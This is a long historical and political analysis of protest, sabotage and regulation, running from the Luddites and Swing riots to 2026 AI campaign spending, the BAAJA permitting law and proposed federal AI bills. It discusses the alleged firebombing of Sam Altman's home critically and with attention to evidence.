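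A small crowd might do harm by revealing how few people care enough to come. In a model by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, politicians learn from turnout how many people share a complaint and how strongly they feel. If polls show that most people want AI regulated but only 300 protest in a city of millions, a minister may conclude that the support is shallow. Madestam and colleagues doubt that information explains most of what protests do, since a politician who knows it rained should not infer much from a low turnout. The effects they measured in Congress also lasted through 2010, when politicians had plenty of newer information. They think that people who met at the rallies and went on to work together mattered more.

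If they are right, organisers should worry less about how a crowd looks on television and more about what its members do next. Sixty people who protest and then go home achieve little, but the London protesters of June 2025 complained specifically that Google had released a model without honouring its promises on risk assessment. That August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation. Politicians could sign it without supporting a halt to AI development. The letter may have resulted more from lobbying than from the protest, and it did not force Google to do anything.

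Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, had found an earlier PauseAI protest too small and brief. He told Transformer that campaigners put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". A few people can apply this kind of pressure, but a company can get used to them.

A movement's growth may depend more on events than on what organisers do. In July 2025 Shu guessed there was about a one-in-three chance that some event would bring millions of people into protests over AI within two years. Shu thought the most likely triggers were large-scale job losses or a government surveillance scheme. Existing small groups could then give newcomers something to join but, like the Knights of Labor, they might struggle to keep them.

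Miller finds hope in the British campaign against slavery, which quickly won over much of the public. Its founding committee formed in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years later. Campaigners who want to limit corporate power might accept that pace, but it would be far too slow for those who expect AI to take over its own development within a few years.

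## Sabotage, violence and radical wings

Some people lose patience with slow campaigns, and others have no lawful way to campaign. A few of them have broken machines or attacked their owners. The most famous are the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1816 and signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd.

### The Luddites

The Luddite movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire and nearby counties, who made stockings on hand-powered frames. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of knitted cloth. They had no objection to the frame itself, which had been invented more than 200 years earlier. Luddites broke these employers' frames and often left other frames in the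 same village alone. In about a year they destroyed roughly 1,000 frames, out of perhaps 25,000 in the region.

The croppers of Yorkshire did object to the machines themselves. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy shears, and they earned good wages. Gig mills and shearing frames let a few less-skilled workers do the job of many croppers. In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers attacked mills that had steam-powered looms. War had cut off much of Britain's export trade, and food was expensive, so many people in all three areas were already short of work and money.

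Workers had few legal ways to bargain. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime to join with others to demand higher pay. The croppers hired lawyers to enforce a Tudor law against gig mills, but Parliament suspended it in 1803 and repealed it in 1809. The House of Commons refused weavers a minimum wage in 1808. In 1812 the knitters petitioned for a law against cut-ups and other abuses, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. Some bargaining went on anyway, because workers formed secret unions and magistrates enforced the Combination Acts unevenly.

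Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. That April, about 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire. The owner and a handful of soldiers and workers fought them off, fatally wounding two. Later that month, croppers ambushed and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three of them for Horsfall's murder.

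The knitters won some raises, which did not last, and the croppers lost their trade. According to figures that the historian E. P. Thompson quotes, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817. By then 1,170 of 3,378 croppers were out of work and another 1,445 worked only part-time.

### Machine-breaking as bargaining

Eric Hobsbawm argued in *The Machine Breakers* (1952) that much of this destruction was "collective bargaining by riot". Early unions had no strike funds and little control over members scattered across dozens of villages. If strikers broke the frames, employers could not use replacement workers. An employer who owned only a few frames might face ruin, so the threat alone was often enough. The Flint strikers of 1937 also needed control of the machinery, but they got it by occupying the plant and kept the machines intact.

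Hobsbawm's reading suits the knitters better than the croppers, because the croppers wanted the machines gone, which left employers little to offer. Hobsbawm himself treated hostility to labour-saving machines as a separate kind of machine-breaking. Malcolm Thomis, who published a history of the Luddites in 1970, doubted that the same people bargained and broke frames, since Nottinghamshire's union leaders were petitioning Parliament while the attacks went on. Thompson thought some Luddites hoped for a revolution. The disagreement is hard to resolve because Luddites swore oaths of secrecy, and much of the surviving evidence comes from magistrates and paid informers.

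Even if Hobsbawm was right about the knitters, machine-breaking would give much less leverage to workers replaced by software. A company can run the same program from data centers in several countries, so damaging one building would not stop it. Even in the Luddites' time, some employers could move. After Luddites wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough in 1816, he moved the business to Devon, where he had already bought a mill.

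### The Swing riots

Farm labourers in southern and eastern England had more success against machines. Many of them depended on threshing grain by hand for their winter wages, and a threshing machine could finish the work in a fraction of the time. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to break the machines. Over the next two years, others across the south and east also broke machines, burned barns and haystacks, and demanded higher pay. They signed their letters to farmers with the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

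In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched regional newspapers for farm-sale advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, then compared about 10,000 parishes using records of nearly 3,000 incidents. Parishes with an advertised machine were about twice as likely to have a riot, although most of them had no riot.

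That comparison could mislead if farmers bought machines in places that were already tense. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type, much as other economists used rain to study marches. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop that early threshing machines handled best, so farmers there had more reason to buy one whatever their relations with their labourers. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and more riots. The method would still overstate the machines' effect if wheat farming led to riots in some other way, for example by leaving more people without work in winter.

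Machines led to less rioting where labourers could find other jobs nearby, and to more rioting where enclosure had taken away the common land where poor families kept animals. This suggests that the anger of clerks displaced by AI will depend on what other jobs they can find as well as on the software.

The rioters killed nobody, but the courts sentenced 252 people to death. The government hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 rioters to Australia. Farmers in many villages agreed to raise wages, at least for a time. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that these labourers were the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

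The riots may have caused only part of that delay. Local taxes supported unemployed labourers, so a farmer who saved wages by using a machine could pay more in tax. Some farmers disliked the machines and let rioters destroy them, and magistrates in part of Norfolk urged farmers to give them up. Such farmers might have stopped using the machines without the riots. Steam-powered threshers spread widely in the middle of the century, so the labourers had at best delayed the change by a couple of decades, which was most of the working life left to a labourer who was 40 in 1830.

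### Radical flanks

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or aims, and it can help or harm the moderate part. If a union asks an insurer for 90 days' notice of layoffs while another group breaks the insurer's windows, the managers might decide that the union is the reasonable party and settle with it. But they might also refuse to settle because they don't want to reward the window-breakers, and customers might blame the union for damage it had no part in.

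The sociologist Herbert Haines found evidence that militant groups helped moderate ones in the American civil rights movement. Donations to moderate organisations rose sharply in the 1960s as militant groups became more prominent, and much of the new money came from foundations and companies. The moderates were also winning major legislation in those years, which could have attracted donors on its own.

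Experiments can separate the two explanations. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reports six in which people read about protesters who used either milder tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Extreme tactics consistently reduced support for the movement, largely regardless of participants' own politics. In five of the six experiments, they also reduced support for its cause. Participants saw the tactics as immoral and identified less with the people who used them.

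Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) then tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change, participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group, whose description varied. Participants supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction. Radical aims without radical tactics had no such effect. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, which made it easier to identify with them.

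The two results are compatible, because a radical group can lose support for itself while gaining some for a more moderate group in the same movement. Together they leave it unclear whether the cause benefits overall. The participants also read descriptions that made clear which group did what, whereas newspaper readers may not know this.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days by climbing the gantries above it. The study surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth. However, the study had no comparison group of people who had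 missed the protests, and a United Nations climate conference was in the news that week, so some people may simply have been paying more attention to climate change.

### Disruption and violence against people

Strikes, sit-ins and the Just Stop Oil protests that delayed drivers are disruption, because they stop people from doing something without injuring them. Breaking a machine destroys property, and shooting its owner is violence against a person. A survey about a blocked motorway is very weak evidence of how the public would respond to a killing. Wasow's estimates of the votes Democrats lost near violent protests in the 1960s give more reason to expect a backlash, though most of those votes were cast after riots, not attacks on individuals.

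An attack on an executive during the Homestead strike of 1892 is a closer precedent. Henry Clay Frick, the manager of Carnegie Steel, had locked out union members at a Pennsylvania steelworks and sent in private guards. At least ten people died when the guards and strikers fought. Much of the public sympathised with the workers. On July 23 Alexander Berkman, an anarchist from New York with no connection to the union, shot and stabbed Frick in his office. Frick survived and soon returned to work. The union condemned the attack, but one of its leaders, Hugh O'Donnell, said that Berkman's bullet "went straight through the heart of the Homestead strike".

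O'Donnell probably exaggerated. State troops had arrived 11 days before Berkman shot Frick and were protecting replacement workers, and the strike lasted until November. But the attack brought Frick public sympathy and didn't help the strikers.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

According to an FBI agent's affidavit in Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early on April 10, 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. The affidavit says he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with kerosene and a document that warned of human extinction and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

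Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. One of his federal charges carries 5 to 20 years in prison. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, accused prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder." The lawyers are arguing over the same distinction between damaging property and trying to harm people.

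In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported Ward's statement that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for August 19. No court had yet ruled on whether the allegations were true.

Three days before the firebombing, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. The city had recently approved a data center in Gibson's district. Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two people over shots at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. Transformer reports that the two had no known connection to Moreno-Gama.

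Campaign groups quickly condemned the firebombing. PauseAI and Stop AI both said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had taken part in no campaigns or events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, although moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would.

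Some people on social media called the attack justified, and one compared the suspect to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. Reactions differed by age, according to Roytburg's *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (2026). A poll cited in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* found that the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22% to 31%.

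But anger about AI does not imply approval of a firebombing, and people who post jokes about an attack are a poor sample of the public. Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), a poll of 504 American adults taken the month after the attack, found that 86% thought it unacceptable to assault someone for a cause they themselves supported, while about 7% thought it acceptable. Even that 7% may be too high because, according to Ohio State University, careless or insincere answers inflate support for extreme positions in online polls. The university cites research in which only about 3% of people supported recent political attacks when asked about them directly.

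Doug McAdam, a sociologist who studies the civil rights movement, told CNN that the wider movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its radical fringe. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues make that plausible, but the effect they found depended on people seeing two distinct groups. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and some online commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". If readers don't know the groups are separate, moderates are more likely to lose support through association with the radicals than to gain it by comparison.

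Polls since April do not isolate the attack's effect on opinion. Most Americans considered AI bad for society in October, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In the Annenberg surveys, views of AI hardly changed between early spring and summer. A large backlash in favour of the companies would probably have shown up in those figures, but the effects of other AI news that year could have hidden a small one.

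### Alarming language and peaceful outlets

After the attack, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some criticism of AI was not responsible and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at the company, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and to suggesting that they should not voice their concerns. Wolfe later said Lehane's full remarks left a better impression because they acknowledged legitimate reasons to question AI.

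Critics of the rhetoric can point to a suspect whose document discussed extinction, and to statements much cruder than a warning, such as John Sherman's remark about burning down the laboratories. A sentence such as "advanced AI could kill everyone" names no violent act, but a person who takes it literally may conclude that almost anything is permissible to prevent that outcome. AI executives have issued similar warnings for years, so campaigners could not remove the idea from public life by softening their own language.

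PauseAI argues that frightened people look for something to do, and that without organised, peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. *Transformer* points out that activists have described climate change as a threat to humanity's survival for decades, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

The climate comparison is good evidence against a large effect, but it cannot rule out a small one. If a warning reached 100 million people and moved one in 50 million to violence, two attacks would follow. The same warning might also lead many others to join a lawful campaign.

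The suspect's history gives PauseAI's argument limited support. He had found peaceful groups, and Ward told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures (Associated Press, 2026). If the allegations are true, access to those groups did not stop him. But an open chat server is a weak form of organisation. Nobody had asked him to run a meeting or recruit a neighbour, and no colleague would have noticed if his behaviour changed. Rules against violent talk protect a group's reputation, but they can also send a troubled person somewhere without such rules.

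In November 2025 Stop AI publicly warned that one of its founders had disappeared and might be a danger to himself or others. It also alerted security staff at the major AI companies, although it knew of no specific threat. It could do this because its members knew him and had gone to his home. PauseAI could not have done the same for a man it knew only from 34 messages.

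## From public pressure to law, and the companies' counter-campaigns

A law can protect people who never joined a union or a protest, and it can bind companies that campaigners have no other way to influence. But judges decide what a law means and officials decide how firmly to enforce it, and companies can keep lobbying and suing for years after most campaigners have stopped.

### Railroad regulation

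In the early 1870s, members of a farmers' association called the Grange joined merchants in persuading Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin to limit what railroads or grain warehouses could charge. In 1877, the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law on warehouses. By then, the railroads had won the repeal of a strict Wisconsin law, two years after it passed in 1874. They had stopped laying track in the state and blamed the law, although a national depression was probably also responsible.

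States had more trouble regulating freight that crossed their borders. The Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Illinois law banned such pricing. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could regulate a journey between states, and the next year Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act.

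The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroads to charge "reasonable and just" rates, banned secret discounts and set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints. It did not define a reasonable rate. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could reject a rate but not set a new one, so a railroad that lost a case could charge slightly less and wait for the next complaint. The railroads won 15 of the 16 rate cases the Court heard between 1887 and 1905.

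Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, had foreseen something like this. In 1892 he advised a railroad president not to try to have the commission abolished, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Congress did not let the commission set maximum rates until 1906, 19 years after creating it.

Historians disagree about whom federal railroad regulation served. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railroad managers had wanted federal rules to stop price wars. Albro Martin replied in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that after 1906 the Interstate Commerce Commission kept rates so low that railroads could not afford to invest. By mid-century, the commission was also protecting existing railroads and trucking firms from new competitors. Starting in 1980, Congress removed most of its powers, and it abolished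 the commission in 1995.

### Ida Tarbell and Standard Oil

Congress aimed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 at the trusts, groups of companies under common control that dominated industries such as oil and sugar. Only one member of Congress voted against it. The act banned agreements "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolise, and left judges to decide what those words covered. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company that refined more than 90% of the country's sugar, reasoning that manufacturing was not commerce.

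John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining at its peak. Ida Tarbell, whose father had been an independent oil producer, investigated the company for *McClure's Magazine*, which published her work in 19 parts from 1902 to 1904. She relied heavily on court records and testimony to legislators. She described an 1872 agreement between railroads and a group of refiners that included Rockefeller. The public rate for carrying crude oil to New York would be $2.56 a barrel. The railroads would refund the refiners $1.06 of this on each barrel they shipped, and would also pay them $1.06 on each barrel a competitor shipped. Oil producers' protests ended the plan within weeks, but Tarbell argued that Rockefeller had already used it to frighten most of Cleveland's refiners into selling to him.

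A federal investigation reported in 1906 that Standard Oil was still getting secret freight rates, and the government sued that November. Tarbell had made the company's methods widely known, though several states had taken it to court before she published anything. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies.

By the time Standard Oil was broken up in 1911, new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had helped competitors reduce its share of refining to about two-thirds. Shareholders received stock in each of the new companies, and its price soon rose, which made Rockefeller richer. Splitting a large AI company in the same way could create more competition without reducing its owners' wealth.

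### Antitrust law against unions

Judges were quicker to use the Sherman Act against workers. In 1894 the Pullman company, which made railroad sleeping cars, cut wages but not the rents in its company town outside Chicago. The American Railway Union supported Pullman's strikers by refusing to handle trains that included the company's cars, which stopped much of the rail traffic west of Chicago. Richard Olney, by then attorney general, obtained a court order against the boycott, based partly on the Sherman Act. President Cleveland sent troops to enforce the order. The union's leader, Eugene Debs, went to jail for six months, and the union collapsed. The Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 1895 on broader grounds, without deciding whether the Sherman Act applied.

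The hatters' union organised a national boycott of Dietrich Loewe, a manufacturer in Danbury, Connecticut, who refused to recognise it. In 1908 the US Supreme Court ruled that the boycott illegally restrained trade between states. Loewe eventually won about $250,000 from the individual members he had sued, and some of them faced losing their homes until other unions raised money to pay him.

In 1914 Congress declared that human labour "is not a commodity", and Samuel Gompers celebrated. But in 1921 the Supreme Court read the new law narrowly and allowed court orders against secondary boycotts to continue. Congress stopped most of those orders in 1932. By then unions had faced the Sherman Antitrust Act for 42 years, though few of its supporters in Congress had described it as a law about unions.

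### The Wagner and Taft-Hartley Acts

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, known as the Wagner Act, gave most private-sector workers a legal right to organise, bargain and strike. Employers could no longer dismiss people for supporting a union or set up unions they controlled. A federal board could hold elections, and an employer had to bargain with a union that won a majority.

Scholars disagree about why the 1935 Wagner Act passed. In a 1989 article, the political scientist Michael Goldfield credited the huge strikes of 1934 in cities such as Minneapolis and San Francisco. Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold answered that the elections that November, which enlarged the Democrats' majorities, mattered more. The strikes and the elections came within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

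Strikes and elections helped the act survive. Many employers ignored it at first because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down, as it had other New Deal laws. Roosevelt's landslide in November 1936 ended any hope of early repeal, and in February 1937 he proposed adding justices to the Court. The justices heard the main case on February 10 and 11, and on the second day General Motors settled with the strikers in Flint. Congress had based the act on its power over interstate commerce, and the government argued that labour disputes interrupted that commerce. This was difficult to deny while car plants were idle across several states.

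The Court upheld the act in April by five votes to four. Nobody can be sure why the deciding justice, Owen Roberts, voted that way. He had already sided with the liberals in a private vote on minimum wages in December 1936. That was after the election, but before the Flint strike began or Roosevelt announced his plan.

Union membership rose from under 4 million in 1935 to about 14 million in 1945. In the year after the war, around 5 million workers went on strike, and many voters blamed unions for shortages. The National Association of Manufacturers, which had fought the Wagner Act from the start, stopped asking for its repeal and presented new limits on unions as a matter of balance. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1946 and passed the Taft-Hartley Act the following June over President Truman's veto.

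Besides restricting secondary boycotts, the act gave employers more freedom to campaign against unions and removed supervisors' right to organise. It also let states ban contracts that require everyone in a unionised workplace to pay the union, and 26 states now do. Truman promised repeal when he ran in 1948. He won, and Democrats regained Congress, but southern Democrats joined Republicans to keep the law.

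### Proposition 22

Technology companies ran an unusually expensive counter-campaign in California in 2020. A state law passed the year before would have made most drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft employees, entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies wrote a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to keep the drivers independent contractors. The companies spent about $205 million, while their opponents, mainly unions, spent about $20 million.

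The campaign told voters that drivers wanted the freedom to choose their hours and that many would lose work if they became employees. Uber also promoted the measure inside its app, which let it reach customers and drivers at almost no cost. In August a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees, and the companies said they would suspend service in the state. An appeals court paused the order hours before the deadline.

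Proposition 22 also guaranteed drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and completing it. Where the minimum wage was $14, the guaranteed rate was $16.80 an hour. A driver who spent 40 minutes of each hour on trips was therefore guaranteed $11.20 an hour, plus 30 cents a mile for expenses.

About 59% of voters supported the measure, and the companies spent roughly $20 for each Yes vote. Some of those voters may have believed they were helping drivers, and some drivers did prefer to remain contractors. The measure required a seven-eighths majority of legislators to amend it, and it counted any law on collective bargaining by drivers as an amendment.

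A trial judge ruled the whole measure unconstitutional in 2021. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in 2023 but struck out the part about collective bargaining, and in 2024 the California Supreme Court upheld the drivers' status as contractors. With the collective bargaining part gone, legislators could pass a law on drivers' unions by an ordinary majority, and they did so in 2025. The law covers about 800,000 drivers. An organisation supported by 10% of active drivers can get their contact details, and one supported by 30% can bargain for all of them. Independent businesses that agree on prices can break antitrust law, so the state supervises the bargaining to protect the drivers from the kind of lawsuit Loewe brought.

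Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition to the union law in return for another law that cut the insurance they must carry. The union law did not cover delivery drivers, whom Proposition 22 had also made contractors. Uber and Lyft's drivers remained contractors, which the companies had spent most of the $205 million to ensure. But unions kept lobbying after the Proposition 22 vote and won back part of what they had lost in it.

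### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies and their investors prepared for the 2026 elections by copying the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake, a political committee funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $130 million on congressional races. It used roughly $40 million of that to try to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, with advertisements that barely mentioned cryptocurrency. Brown lost, and in 2025 Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted.

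Leading the Future, the AI industry's equivalent, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and had reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Its largest backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife. It wanted a single set of light national rules in place of state laws. The best-funded group on the other side was Public First Action, led by two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. These donations and commitments predate most of the campaign, so they show how unequal the two sides' funding was at the start, not their final spending.

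Democrats won both houses of Congress in the election. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups, though better funded, had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Associated Press saw a clearer effect from data centers, reporting in MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) that anger over them and over electricity prices had helped Democrats who promised to restrict the centers.

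A political committee's record of wins is poor evidence of its influence. Fairshake could claim victory in more than 50 races in 2024 partly because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. In 2026, a group that happened to support more Democrats would have looked effective even if its advertisements changed no votes. Leading the Future may also have had influence that election results don't show, if legislators avoided the subject of AI because they feared its advertisements.

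### The permitting law

Four weeks after the election, the outgoing Congress passed a law that many opponents of data centers had protested. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, nuclear plants and other projects. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, with 15 Democrats voting for it (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, and President Trump signed it two days later.

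The law sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and exempts projects in which the federal government has only a small role. Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court. The law also makes it harder for a new administration to withdraw final permits (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026), which protects both wind farms and pipelines from a president who opposes them.

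Another part of BAAJA directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Martin Heinrich, one of the law's Democratic sponsors, estimated that data centers could contribute $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy. That figure comes from a consultancy's report, and the outcome will depend on the rules regulators write. The railroads' experience after 1887 suggests that few voters will watch the rule-writing as closely as the companies do.

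About 30 people protested in the rain outside the Brooklyn home of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, on November 6. *Protestors return to Schumer's apartment to slam his support* (Pak, 2026) reports that a similar number returned four days later, after he had voted to advance BAAJA. The protesters objected that faster permits would help gas pipelines that supply data centers, polluting the air and raising bills, according to The Indypendent's *New Yorkers Tell Schumer* (2026). They also wanted to keep the environmental and historic preservation laws that BAAJA changes, some of which protect tribal lands. Voters had approved dozens of local measures against data centers on November 3, and one protester said this gave opponents "a mandate".

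Opponents also objected to the timing. New York Communities for Change's *Stop the Dirty Data Center Deal!*, a call to join the protests, accused the bill's supporters of choosing the weeks after an election because public scrutiny is lowest then. MPR News reported that Republican leaders did want to finish before Democrats took control in January. But the bill had been public since September, and its supporters included Democrats who would still be in the Senate the next year.

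AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls the act a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry that offers only token protection to people who pay electricity bills. It also says the act overrides the few ways local, state and tribal authorities can hold technology companies to account. That may overstate the effect on town councils, since the changes Edwards and MPR News describe concern federal reviews and lawsuits, not zoning. A data center on private land often needs no federal environmental review, so the act would help it mainly by speeding up the pipelines and power lines it depends on.

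Groetzinger (2026) reports in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* that Oregon's two senators held up debate on the bill the day before the Senate passed it, over an attempt to keep data centers off public land.

Opponents of BAAJA focused on data centers, although the permitting bill covers many other kinds of project. Within hours of its release, environmental groups were planning to link the bill to data centers, according to a leaked transcript cited in Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). This framing made sense, given how unpopular data centers are. Supporters answered that the bill made data centers pay, and some claimed it would not help the industry at all. Heatmap rejected that claim, as well as the idea that the bill was an unqualified gift to the industry.

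The Protect American AI Act, a narrower bill that would have limited environmental lawsuits against data center permits, had met more resistance in the spring. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* describes a campaign against it, and in March a House committee postponed its vote (Bloomberg Government, *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel*, 2026). That bill offered little to anyone except an unpopular industry. BAAJA offered construction work to unions and power lines to renewable energy companies, and it let politicians say they were lowering electricity bills. Its supporters built a broader coalition than its opponents did. The AFL-CIO supported it, while the NAACP and several large environmental groups opposed it. Geman (2026) notes in *The House sent a bill to President Trump's desk* that most Democrats voted no even though renewable energy groups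 supported the bill.

### Three bills on advanced AI

Laws about AI systems themselves are less advanced. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would do nothing about AI before the election, except perhaps pass a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. By December 4, members had put forward three substantial proposals, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

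| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding safety standards, and liability when a model harms outsiders in ways nobody intended |
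| Pace of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three bills would reduce the power of a few executives by taking some decisions away from their companies, and the SAFE AI Act would take away the most. But the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe do not change who owns the models or the computers, and they could help the largest companies. If a licence cost $20 million in tests and lawyers, Google could easily afford it, while a start-up might give up. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July tried to limit this problem by basing requirements on a developer's size. The bills would also give a lot of power to the commerce secretary, who could use it to punish a company the president disliked.

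These measures would do even less about displacement. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act covers actions the developer did not intend. An insurer that replaces its clerks with a model is using it as intended, so the clerks could not sue under it. Limits on the growth of capabilities might delay some future layoffs, but employers could still adopt models already on sale. Hashim and colleagues mention no provisions on severance, retraining or bargaining, although they may have left out parts of the bill in a short news article. Unions that want such rules would probably have to win them in a labour law like the PRO Act or a separate bill.

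Campaigners have gained most on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many of these laws for three years. In September a large group of safety, consumer and civic organisations wrote to Senate leaders, asking them to let states go further than Congress. None of December's three bills overrides stronger state laws. The letter may have had little to do with the change, because the election and a summer of incidents involving AI agents also came between the June draft and the December bills. Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner on the earlier version, has not formally joined the new one, and the party that wanted uniform national rules will still hold the presidency in 2027.

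Companies are writing proposals too. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make the release of a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Anthropic had also given Public First Action its $20 million. A company can help elect candidates who favour regulation and still try to influence what they enact. The Wagner Act's opponents also tried to influence legislation when they asked for balance instead of repeal.

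### When voters beat money

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins when the public is not paying attention. Managers know more about technical subjects than legislators, and legislators have little to lose by deferring to them. When voters care, that expertise counts for less, because a politician who sides with an unpopular company may lose an election.

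The side that spends more can still lose. In 2010 the Californian utility PG&E spent about $46 million on a ballot measure to make it harder for cities to set up their own electricity services. Opponents spent around $100,000, and the measure failed with 47% of the vote. The AI industry's defeats in November fit the same pattern.

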